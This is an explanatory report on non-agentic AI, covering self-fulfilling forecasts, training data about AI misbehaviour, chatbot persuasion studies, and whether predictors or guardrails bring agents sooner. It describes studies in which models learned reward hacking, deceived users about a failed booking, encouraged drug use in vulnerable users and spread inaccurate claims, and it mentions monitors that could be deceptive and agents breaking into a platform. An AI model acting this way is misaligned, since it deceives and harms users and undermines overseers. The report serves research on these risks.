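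Hudson's approach is to ask for conditional forecasts, such as the chance of failure if the government guarantees deposits and the chance if it doesn't. If the forecast affects the bank only through the government's decision, each answer already accounts for that effect. But the predictor can now gain by influencing the decision. In an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010), one action leads to a good result half the time and another only a quarter of the time. If the predictor is honest, the decision-maker picks the first action, and the predictor's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If the predictor falsely gives the first action a 20 per cent chance of a good result, the decision-maker picks the second, and the expected score rises to −0.56 because the second action's result is easier to predict.

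Hudson therefore uses two or more predictors and scores each on how far it beats the others. Steering the decision towards a predictable action raises every predictor's accuracy equally, so it improves none of their scores. Hudson proves that if the decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast for each action and then picks the best action, every equilibrium leads to the action the decision-maker would prefer if fully informed. In a toy environment, training on this objective also removed manipulative behaviour that models had already learned.

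This seems the most promising of the scoring remedies, though the main proof assumes that every predictor has the true probabilities. In practice, one predictor may have better information than the others about a particular action, and it could gain by steering the decision towards that action.

Another option is not to reward influence at all. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if a training method treats the resulting probabilities as given while it adjusts the forecast, it leads to fixed points under suitable conditions, without favouring any one of them. The forecasts are then honest, but whether the bank survives again depends on the starting point. If the government guarantees deposits and depositors trust the guarantee, however, a frightening forecast no longer causes a run, and the fixed point at 98 per cent disappears whichever predictor is in use.

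### Predictions about AI in an AI's training data

A prediction can also influence a system that learns from it. Language models train on text from the internet, including novels about murderous computers and research papers on how AI might deceive people. If a model learns from this text how AI systems behave, it may behave the same way once its developers tell it that it is an AI system. Alex Turner called this self-fulfilling misalignment in 2025.

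An Anthropic team trained models on invented documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it (*Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, January 2025). Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task. Models became more prone to it when the documents described Claude as often doing it, and less prone when they described Claude as never doing it. Later training similar to Anthropic's normal procedure removed the most serious forms.

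In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI and stories about evil machines, replacing about 9 per cent of the main training data. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

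The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor loyal to itself. The first column of the table shows results for situations like those in the invented documents, and the second shows results for situations the documents did not cover.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
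|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The filtering result is the best evidence that existing writing about AI makes models somewhat worse. Adding more bad examples had only a small effect, and none on scenarios the documents did not cover. The good examples had by far the largest effect.

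Tice and colleagues trained their models further, as developers do before release. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model that had seen good examples. The model with extra bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one, perhaps because later training can correct a behaviour more easily when the model already represents it clearly. But when the researchers added the bad examples only near the end of the initial training, some of the harm persisted.

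These are small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the cost of training allowed only one run of each kind. A model may behave differently as an agent with tools than it does in a quiz, and the further training was much lighter than leading companies use. The results make it plausible that predictions of AI misbehaviour contribute to it, but they are far from showing that such predictions could cause a catastrophe.

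These results also give people who write about AI risk little reason to stop. The model that behaved best was trained on all the ordinary warnings and horror stories too, and it did much better than the model whose developers had removed them from its training data.

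## Can a model manipulate people without planning to?

A model can manipulate people without planning to, if manipulation depends on how an influence works on a person and not on what the influencer intended. A published forecast influences people by telling them what to expect. A chatbot can also use arguments, flattery or fear, and it may have learned to do this without ever comparing the effects of two replies. In experiments, chatbots that don't reason before they answer have shifted people's political opinions by around ten points on a 100-point scale in one conversation. They seem to do this mostly by making many claims, some of them false. There is much less evidence of the patient, personal manipulation people might fear from a planner.

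### Influence without intention

Many philosophers think manipulation must be intentional. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, covers Robert Noggle's account of it as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. Someone who guilt-trips a friend, for example, tries to make the friend feel more guilt than the situation warrants. A network that only gives learned replies isn't attempting anything, so on this view it cannot manipulate. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes a definition under which a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. By that definition, a model without search could still mislead its users, but only incidentally.

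Other definitions leave intention out. Anne Barnhill's requires only that someone directly influences a person's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of those standards, in a way that is typically not in her interest. Michael Klenk, writing in Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, looks for influence that nobody intended but that is not accidental. His example is YouTube's recommender system, which optimises for engagement. If angry viewers watch for longer, such a system will keep making people angry because anger keeps them watching.

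We can combine these two ideas by calling an influence manipulative if it gets round a person's reasoning and the system produces it because something similar has worked on people before. This definition includes a chatbot that learned guilt trips from human letters, but not one that frightens somebody by making a factual mistake. To deal with the system's lack of intention in law, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests either attributing the designers' or user's intention to the system, or asking only whether the harm was foreseeable, as in negligence.

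Intention affects what a manipulator does when the first approach fails, though the person being manipulated may not care which definition of manipulation is right. A manipulator who wants a particular result will try something else, while a model with a learned habit may just repeat it.

### Where the skill comes from

If a charity asks a chatbot to write to its donors, the chatbot's skill at getting money out of them could come from three sources.

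- **Copying.** The model has learned from a vast number of appeals, adverts and sermons. Their writers thought about how readers would react, and the model reproduces what they wrote.
- **Instructions.** The charity tells the model to make readers feel guilty. The aim belongs to the charity, and the model only has to know what a guilt-inducing letter looks like.
- **Reward.** A developer trains the model on which letters brought in money, or on which replies users liked. Training tries out variations and strengthens those that had the desired effect.

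Only training with reward involves a search over effects on people, and that search happens during training. It produces an amortised policy, in which the model uses what the search found without searching itself, like a chess network trained on the moves of a search program. Such a model can write a letter that gets donors to pay without predicting what they will do.

### Debates and elections

In an encouraging early study in 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could argue people out of conspiracy theories. Three rounds of conversation reduced belief, and the effect lasted even among the most committed believers, according to *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*. Persuading people with good evidence isn't manipulation, but the study showed that a chatbot could change beliefs that many had thought were fixed.

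*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. Some of the human and AI debaters received personal information about their opponent. With this information, GPT-4 had 81.2 per cent higher odds than an uninformed human of bringing its opponent closer to its side. This means GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two in 64.4 per cent of the cases where they differed (1.812/2.812). Without the information, its odds were 21.9 per cent higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

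In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) report a calculation error and withdraw their earlier conclusion that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive. The estimated benefit of the data is still large, at 48.7 per cent, but its confidence interval runs from −2.9 to 127.6 per cent. The experiment was too small to show whether GPT-4's persuasiveness came from the personal data or from its general skill.

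Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly matched 2,306 citizens with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) puts this at roughly four times the average effect of political adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. The researchers had told the chatbots to be respectful and stick to facts, but a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025) warned of "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

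Comparing chatbots with adverts from earlier studies is risky because the participants and settings differ. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared the two within one experiment, part of a project with 19,145 participants. A campaign video about college tuition for illegal immigrants raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and conversations with four chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. The video lasted a minute at most, while the typical conversation lasted seven turns, so some of the chatbots' advantage may come from holding people's attention for longer.

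Grok 4, which reasons before it answers, was about as persuasive as GPT-4.1, which doesn't. This is weak evidence about the effect of runtime search, since the two models differ in many other ways, but it gives no sign that reasoning first makes a chatbot more persuasive.

### What makes a model more persuasive?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the causes in the largest study so far, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. None of the models was a reasoning model, so the study is unusually relevant to systems without runtime search.

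The table shows what each change added, in percentage points, and whether anybody or anything compared replies by their effect on people.

| Change | Added persuasion | Who compared replies by their effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more training compute, with identical chat training | 1.8 | Nobody |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | Nobody |
| Training on about 9,000 successful conversations | 0.3 (not significant) | The researchers, once, when choosing the conversations |
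| Picking the best of at least 12 replies (open models) | 2.3 | A second model, at every turn |
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 | A second model, in one version |

The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the user's mind, then used it to pick the best reply. They describe this as a form of post-training, but the system ranks candidate replies by their predicted effect on a person while it is running. This is consequentialist search in an outer loop, even though the model writing the replies does no searching.

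More persuasive set-ups tended to make more fact-checkable claims, and each extra claim was associated with an additional shift in opinion of about 0.3 points. Their claims were also less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was prompted to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinion by 15.9 points, using 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7 per cent of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

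The false claims may not be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell slightly but it became no more persuasive. Falsehoods seem to be a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly. It is hard to say whether this counts as manipulation. People who change their minds after hearing a lot of apparent evidence are reasoning fairly sensibly, but they can't check twenty claims in a nine-minute chat. The pattern may not hold for every model. Chen and colleagues found that the same information prompt made GPT-4.1 considerably less persuasive.

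Instructions can also lead a model to use familiar forms of manipulation, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and checked its replies for eight manipulative cues. When they told the model to use such cues, 30.3 per cent of its replies on public policy contained at least one. When they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone, 8.8 per cent of its replies still did.

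On policy questions, both versions of the chatbot changed more minds than static information cards did, but the openly manipulative version was not significantly better than the other. On health questions, it did change more people's preferences. Counting manipulative phrases is thus a poor way to predict who will change their mind. It also cannot show whether the model intended to manipulate anyone, since Gemini 3 Pro can reason before it replies and might have planned some of the cues.

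### How much comes from copying alone?

Hackenburg and colleagues trained several open models on the same ordinary conversations, with no reward for changing anyone's mind. One of these, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, shifted opinion by about 6 points. Picking its most persuasive replies raised this to about 9, which matched a much larger commercial model. So roughly two-thirds of the final effect came from copying and instructions, and one-third from selecting replies by their effect.

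That share would probably fall with stronger selection. The researchers compared only replies to the same prompt and call their result a likely lower bound. The effect of developers' own training is harder to judge. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, more than the researchers expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI rewarded the newer version for pleasing people or changed something else.

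A smaller study points the other way. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model in stages and had 835 people read its texts on ten political questions. Training on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training to prefer the arguments that had changed the most minds added only 0.03, which was not statistically significant, so the gain in persuasiveness seems to have come almost entirely from copying.

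There are two reasons not to rely on that result. The model had first learned from conspiracy websites, so training on ordinary arguments may have partly repaired its writing. GPT-4 was also no more persuasive than a neutral text, unlike in most other experiments, which suggests that the test was not very sensitive. Both studies started from models that already had some chat training, so neither shows what a model learns from raw text alone. They do support the claims that a model can be moderately persuasive without any training that rewards persuasion, and that better imitation makes it more persuasive.

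### Training a model to please

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is the most familiar example of influence that nobody intended. Some of it could come from imitating human text. People who reply to an opinion online often agree with it, so a network that predicts likely replies will tend to agree too. Training on approval then rewards agreement directly.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, cite earlier evidence that language models are sycophantic and that training on human ratings may contribute. Their own experiments show how far such training can go. They took a small Llama model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play its users. The procedure was simple:

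1. The model talks to many simulated users, who give some of its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
2. Training makes the approved replies more likely and the others less likely.
3. The updated model talks to more users, and the process repeats until approval stops rising.

On political questions, the model often agreed with users at the start, and by the end it agreed with even extreme views. Since it had been through chat training, we can't attribute its initial sycophancy to copying alone. It also learned behaviour that was rare or absent before. When a flight booking failed, it told the user that the booking had succeeded, or asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. As a therapist, it encouraged drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement.

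In one version, only 2 per cent of the users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to give it to them and to behave properly with nearly everyone else. This targeting doesn't require a plan. Each conversation began with background information, which for the vulnerable users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Harmful replies earned approval after those hints and disapproval elsewhere, so training taught the model to produce such replies when the hints appeared. The training method explored only by random sampling.

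Williams and colleagues also let the trained models write private reasoning before they replied. Some of this reasoning was consistent with strategic manipulation, but more often it contained distorted justifications for whatever training had rewarded. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the manipulation. Filtering bad conversations out of the training data helped in some cases, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation.

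The users were simulated, and the researchers admit that some scenarios were unrealistic. Harm to real users is harder to measure, partly because ethics committees would not let researchers cause much of it. Akbulut and colleagues tested real users with small sums of money. In their finance experiments, people who had talked to Gemini were more likely to stake a bonus on their chosen investments than people who had read cards. This shows that a chatbot can affect what people do as well as what they say, but losing a dollar is much less serious than starting to take drugs on a chatbot's advice.

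### A campaign that lasts for months

A skilled human manipulator can spend months on one person, remembering what she said, noticing that guilt failed and sympathy worked, and waiting until she has lost her job before asking for anything. The experiments above don't train or test this, since Williams and colleagues' conversations last one or two turns and Hackenburg and colleagues' last at most ten. Copying human writing probably doesn't teach it well either, because few texts record a whole campaign and the reasons for each step.

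A human operator could do the planning by keeping a file on the target, pasting it into each request and deciding when to change tactics, while the model writes the messages. His time would limit how many people he could target. At ten minutes per target per week, he could handle 240 targets in a 40-hour week. A scaffold could remove that limit by storing the files and prompting the model to choose which approach to try next. The whole system would then be choosing actions by their expected effect on a person, and keeping search out of the model would not prevent this.

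So far, though, knowing more about a person has made models little more persuasive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, no form of personalisation increased persuasion by more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These studies gave the models a short profile rather than months of correspondence, so they provide little evidence about blackmail or romance fraud, where the manipulator's power over the victim comes from their relationship.

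### Small effects and large audiences

There are good reasons to expect smaller effects outside experiments. Researchers pay participants to take part, whereas most people can close a chat when the chatbot starts to lecture them. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, and it is unclear how that affected the results. Hackenburg and colleagues found that only 36 to 42 per cent of the original shift remained a month later, so a change of ten points would have shrunk to about four. One of the researchers behind the voter study told Scientific American that a shift of a couple of points is "not a huge effect". *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that models are less persuasive when people perceive them as politically biased.

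The usual reply is that a small effect matters if it reaches enough people. Suppose that in an election with 10 million voters, a campaign's chatbot talks to 5 per cent of them and gets 3 per cent of those to switch sides. Those 15,000 people would change the margin by 0.3 percentage points, which would decide only a very close race. If an assistant that half the voters already use were slanted the same way and persuaded the same share of them, the margin would move by 3 points. Reach therefore matters more here than skill, and the company that runs a popular assistant reaches far more voters than any campaign. Chen and colleagues worry that someone could take control of systems people already rely on for political information.

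The argument from scale is convincing for elections, but rival campaigns can use chatbots too, and their efforts may partly cancel out. A secret slant in a popular assistant would also leave evidence in millions of conversations, where journalists and researchers could look for it.

The average effect of persuasion matters less when a manipulator needs only one person. Someone who wants access to a secure laboratory can approach several employees until one gives in. An average shift of a few points is almost no guide to how the most susceptible person in fifty will respond, and Williams and colleagues' model learned to find that person.

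## Does non-agentic AI bring agentic AI sooner?

Non-agentic AI probably does bring agentic AI sooner. A programmer can easily turn a predictor into an agent by writing a short scaffold around it, though the agent may be a poor one. Researchers can also use a system's answers to build agents faster. It is harder to judge how much answers alone help, because the most striking recent figures on AI research come from agents. Capable agents already exist, so the open question is how much sooner stronger ones would arrive.

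### Turning a predictor into an agent

Bengio and colleagues warned that their non-agentic system would become an agent if a user kept asking it what to do and carrying out the answers. A scaffold can take the user's place:

```
repeat until the goal is reached or time runs out:
    list some possible actions
    for each action:
        ask the predictor how likely success is if we do this now
    carry out the action with the highest probability
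    add what happened to the next round of questions
```

Suppose the goal is to recruit 1,000 patients for a drug trial within a year. A language model lists three actions, and the predictor gives the probabilities in the middle column, which are invented for this example.

| Action | Chance of success | Chance of success without serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Write to more hospitals | 30% | 29% |
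| Pay hospitals for each patient they refer | 45% | 40% |
| Leave the side effects out of the consent form | 60% | 5% |

The scaffold sends out the misleading consent form because that option has the highest probability, 60 per cent. A month later it adds the number of new patients to its questions, gets new probabilities and chooses again. If the programmer had asked for the chance of success without serious harm, the scaffold would have paid the hospitals instead.

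The whole system now does consequentialist search, because it compares actions by their predicted effects while it runs. The predictor itself hasn't changed, so tests of it alone would give the same results as before.

Bengio now plans a conversion of this kind himself. In an April 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he explained that an honest predictor can estimate how likely an action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal, and that these estimates are enough to make an agent. He believes modified training can give this agent the same kind of safety guarantees as the predictor. His non-profit, LawZero, intends to build the agent after the non-agentic version.

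### What the predictor must get right

The scaffold needs the predictor to rank actions correctly. If every probability were half the correct value, the scaffold would still choose the same actions. But ranking actions well is difficult, even for a system that forecasts well in other settings.

The predictor has to estimate an action's effects, which past records may not show. For example, trials that paid for referrals may usually have recruited too few patients, because teams only start paying when recruitment is already going badly. A predictor that merely reproduced this pattern would rank payment last even if payment helps.

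The predictor also has to detect small differences between options. In a long task, the best of three emails might raise the chance of final success from 41.0 to 41.2 per cent. If the predictor's errors are around one percentage point, the choice among the emails would be almost random. A programmer can reduce this problem by asking about a nearer outcome, such as whether the hospital will reply within a week. Even then, what happens after the reply depends on the scaffold's later choices, so the predictor must forecast the behaviour of a system that it is part of.

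Picking the action with the highest number also favours actions that the predictor overrates, just as picking the top treatment plan favours plans that were scored too high. The overrated actions will often be unusual ones, for which the predictor had little data.

Training an AI system to act helps with all of this, because the system can learn from the results of its own choices. Gwern (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gives the example of a robot arm. A dataset of random arm movements would contain almost no successful grips, so a system trained only on it could not learn which movements help. A commenter on Bengio's interview similarly doubted that prediction alone could match agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward).

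A converted predictor will therefore probably act less well than an agent that knows as much and has practised acting. Developers who already have good agents would gain little from converting a predictor. Conversion matters more if the predictor knows far more than any available agent, or if somebody wants to get round a law restricting agents.

### How much does advice speed up research?

Speeding up part of a job speeds up the whole job by less. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1−f) + f/s) times faster. For example, if AI makes half the work ten times faster, the whole job becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, times faster. Even if that half took no time, the whole job would only be twice as fast. With a question-answering system, a person still has to set up each experiment, wait for it and act on the result, so much of AI research doesn't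 get faster.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested earlier coding tools in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. Most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in. The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent longer).

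That result is now mainly of historical interest. METR (2026) described a follow-up that began in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers now took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the new ones took 4 per cent less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because 30 to 50 per cent of the developers held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which the researchers had forbidden AI.

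If coding were half of a research project and took 18 per cent less time, the project would go about 10 per cent faster, since the formula gives 1/(0.5 + 0.41) ≈ 1.10. This is a rough guess at how much late-2025 tools could speed up research. It is probably too high for tools that only give advice, because developers were increasingly using agentic tools such as Claude Code by then.

### What the November 2026 figures measure

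OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers agents that do research tasks for its staff. In October, the agents completed without human help an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautioned that the rise may partly reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over, rather than greater ability. A typical researcher said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's staff to keep the agents.

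METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI help. Readers can't check much of this because, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone who looked only at released models could still argue for a single jump with no lasting acceleration, but that the internal models rule this out.

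Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that researchers themselves must have sped up far more than twofold.

1. A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently the algorithms use that power. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
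2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of the work done, so the work must go four to nine times faster.
3. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the pace takes more and more help. Cotra's rough guess for today is ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

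On these assumptions, researchers who worked ten times as fast would find improvements about 3.2 times as fast, compared with only 1.8 times under the simpler formula. The gain is larger because Cotra's model assumes that faster researchers can get more out of each experiment. The choice of formula hardly matters for a small speed-up. If developers take 18 per cent less time, and so work 1.22 times as fast, both formulas give a gain of about 10 per cent.

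None of this evidence shows what would happen if the same models could only answer questions. Agents write code, run it and fix what fails. If a model only gave advice, people would have to do all of that. How much of the speed-up would be lost would vary by task. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. A predictor could probably do much of the monitoring, since the main job is noticing problems, but somebody would have to give it the data. A company could measure the difference by giving a current model to research teams and choosing at random which teams can use it with tools. Until someone does this, the large speed-ups of 2026 are weak evidence that a question-answering system would bring agents much sooner.

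### Gwern's case that agents win

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues against the hope that people could limit AI to giving advice and carry out the actions themselves. Its economic argument is that people become the slowest part of the process. If a person's approval takes up half of a trading program's decision time, improving the program cannot make decisions more than twice as fast. People also make mistakes. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, the humans eventually began to lose games by overruling the program or clicking on the wrong square. Customers also mostly want results, so a driver would rather be taken to a destination than given excellent directions.

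Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and which tools to use. Suppose researchers want to find the lowest dose of a drug that works, to within a thousandth of the possible range. A system that learns from randomly chosen doses needs roughly a thousand results. A system that can choose each dose needs about ten, because it can halve the remaining range each time by testing the middle, and ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. An agent can also behave as a tool by choosing only to give answers, so with enough training it should never do worse than a tool.

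Events since 2016 have supported the economic argument, though this took most of a decade. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) describes a shift from chat to delegated work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the average lawyer or recruiter at the company now generates more than 85 per cent of their output tokens (the pieces of text a model writes) through its agent, Codex. OpenAI sells Codex, so its employees may not be typical users. The share of work they delegate is also smaller than the share of tokens, because agents write far more text per task than chatbots. But agents have also become much more capable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) reports that public models are quickly improving at the skills that AI research needs, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure.

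The argument about intelligence fits the period less well. Reasoning models do benefit from choosing how long to think, and reinforcement learning has made models much better at programming. But general ability came first from networks such as GPT-3, which learned to predict a fixed collection of text without choosing any of it. Gwern had written that a tool "merely gives its best guess on the static current dataset", but such guesses turned out to be very useful. In a later addition, Gwern admits to having thought the danger of planning inside a tool was mostly theoretical before seeing how well GPT-3 could imitate agents.

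Developers then built today's agents by training such text predictors further and giving them tools. This history is the best evidence that non-agentic AI can bring agentic AI sooner. A short scaffold alone was not enough, because the early predictors acted unreliably until developers trained them through practice.

The dose example also shows a limit to the argument. A medical team that asks an oracle for each next dose and reports the result back also needs only ten tests. The team loses some time, which matters in share trading or war but much less in a trial where each result takes a month.

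### Stopping at oracles

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, accepts that people will always have a reason to build agents but thinks this counts in favour of oracles. In *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (2019), he assumes that researchers have learned to build oracles that answer honestly. Somebody will still want to try more powerful and less safe designs, just as they would if researchers had learned to build safe agents. Humanity has to agree to stop somewhere, so he asks where stopping would be easiest.

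He gives two reasons for stopping at oracles. The first is that a rogue employee could turn a carefully restricted agent into an unrestricted one by deleting the code that makes it ask permission, whereas converting an oracle would take more work. The second is that a rule for oracles is simple: "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen." Outside auditors might be able to verify compliance with that rule, while nobody could easily define how cautious an agent has to be.

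Byrnes suggests that if an oracle is too weak for what people need, they could ask it how to build a better oracle or how to design a safe agent. The second use would make non-agentic AI a deliberate step towards agents.

Commenters objected that people may nominally stay in the loop while approving whatever the machine suggests, and that a company that has profited from each upgrade will insist that the next one still counts as a narrow tool, especially if its rivals are upgrading too. Another commenter objected that nobody knows how to build an oracle that isn't secretly an agent. Byrnes replied that he was assuming this problem had been solved and was answering only the claim that oracles could not compete. In 2022 he added a note that the post had some errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

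The technical barrier looks like the weaker of his two reasons. He said it was probably not very high, and a few lines of scaffolding can overcome it if the oracle forecasts well enough. A program can also read pixels from a screen, so a rule would have to cover what people connect to the oracle as well as the oracle itself. The case for a simple rule is stronger, since an auditor can check whether a system has tools or an internet connection. But such a rule, which in 2019 would have stopped something nobody had built, would now take away products that companies depend on.

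### A predictor that guards agents

Bengio would start with a use that lets people keep their agents. Before an agent acts, a predictor estimates the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and a program blocks the action if the probability is too high. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes LawZero's version as a system that watches, judges and blocks the models a company already runs. Companies already use language models as monitors, but Bengio thinks these could themselves be deceptive. LawZero's formal guarantees concern whether its predictor would be honest.

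The guardrail and the scaffold in the recruitment example use almost the same estimate, the probability that an action will lead to a particular outcome. The guardrail rejects actions with a high chance of harm, while the scaffold picks the action with the highest chance of success. Anyone who can query a good guardrail freely therefore has most of what they need to convert it into an agent. A reliable guardrail might also speed up the use of agents more directly, because companies would trust agents with work that now seems too risky. The guardrail could still be worth using if it prevents more harm than the additional agents cause.

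Bengio and colleagues also want non-agentic AI to help people with research, including on AI safety. In the interview, Bengio asked companies not to let untrusted AI systems design their successors, which he called the most dangerous bet the companies are on track to make. An honest predictor could help the companies instead, for example by estimating whether a proposed training method would produce a deceptive model.

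#### Will it come too late?

Critics doubt that any of this will be ready in time. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) says LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, while Wiblin says it has raised about $35 million. Training a model at the scale of the leading ones would cost billions. Bengio said it would take a year or two of engineering to strengthen the demonstration. If progress at the leading companies continues at twice its earlier speed, they will advance as much in two years as they used to in four, and Cotra warns that the speed-up could compound.

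A commenter on the interview thought Scientist AI would be more promising if a global ban on superintelligence came first. Another argued that a predictor would lose to agents even if it knew as much as they did, and compared an army whose AI tells soldiers where to aim with one whose AI fires the gun. Bengio answers that the stakes justify trying even without assurance of success, and that he sees no better path. That is a good reason to fund the work, but it doesn't answer the objection that non-agentic AI could bring agentic AI sooner.

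LawZero's second line of work, retraining existing open models to behave more like Scientist AI, partly answers the timing objection. This approach gives up the mathematical guarantees but could show fairly quickly whether honesty greatly reduces capability. A guardrail also doesn't have to match an agent at everything. It has to recognise harmful actions, which may be easier than inventing them, at least while a weaker system can follow the agent's plans. The timing objection is stronger against Scientist AI as a replacement for the leading agents than as a monitor for them.

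### Would safety research gain more than agent building?

Honest forecasts might help safety researchers more than people building agents. Someone building an agent can try an idea, run a benchmark and keep whatever scores best. A safety researcher often can't find out by trial whether a model would betray its developers, because the model may notice the test and behave well. A trustworthy probability would be more useful where trials are less informative, but the predictor is also hardest to check on those questions.

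Suppose, for illustration, that forecasts make 60 per cent of safety research ten times faster, but only 30 per cent of the work of building agents. Safety research then goes about 2.2 times faster and agent building about 1.4 times faster. If it would have taken six years to make strong agents safe and three years to build them, it now takes about 2.8 and 2.2 years. The gap shrinks from three years to seven months, but the agents are still built before the safety research is finished. To finish the safety research first, somebody would also have to delay the agents or start the research earlier.

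The proportions also depend on who has access and what they ask. A developer could give safety teams the predictor first and refuse questions about building agents, although many questions are useful for both safety and building agents. Companies can also move staff into safety work. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's tally of staff contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026. OpenAI linked the rise to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of its agents' break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

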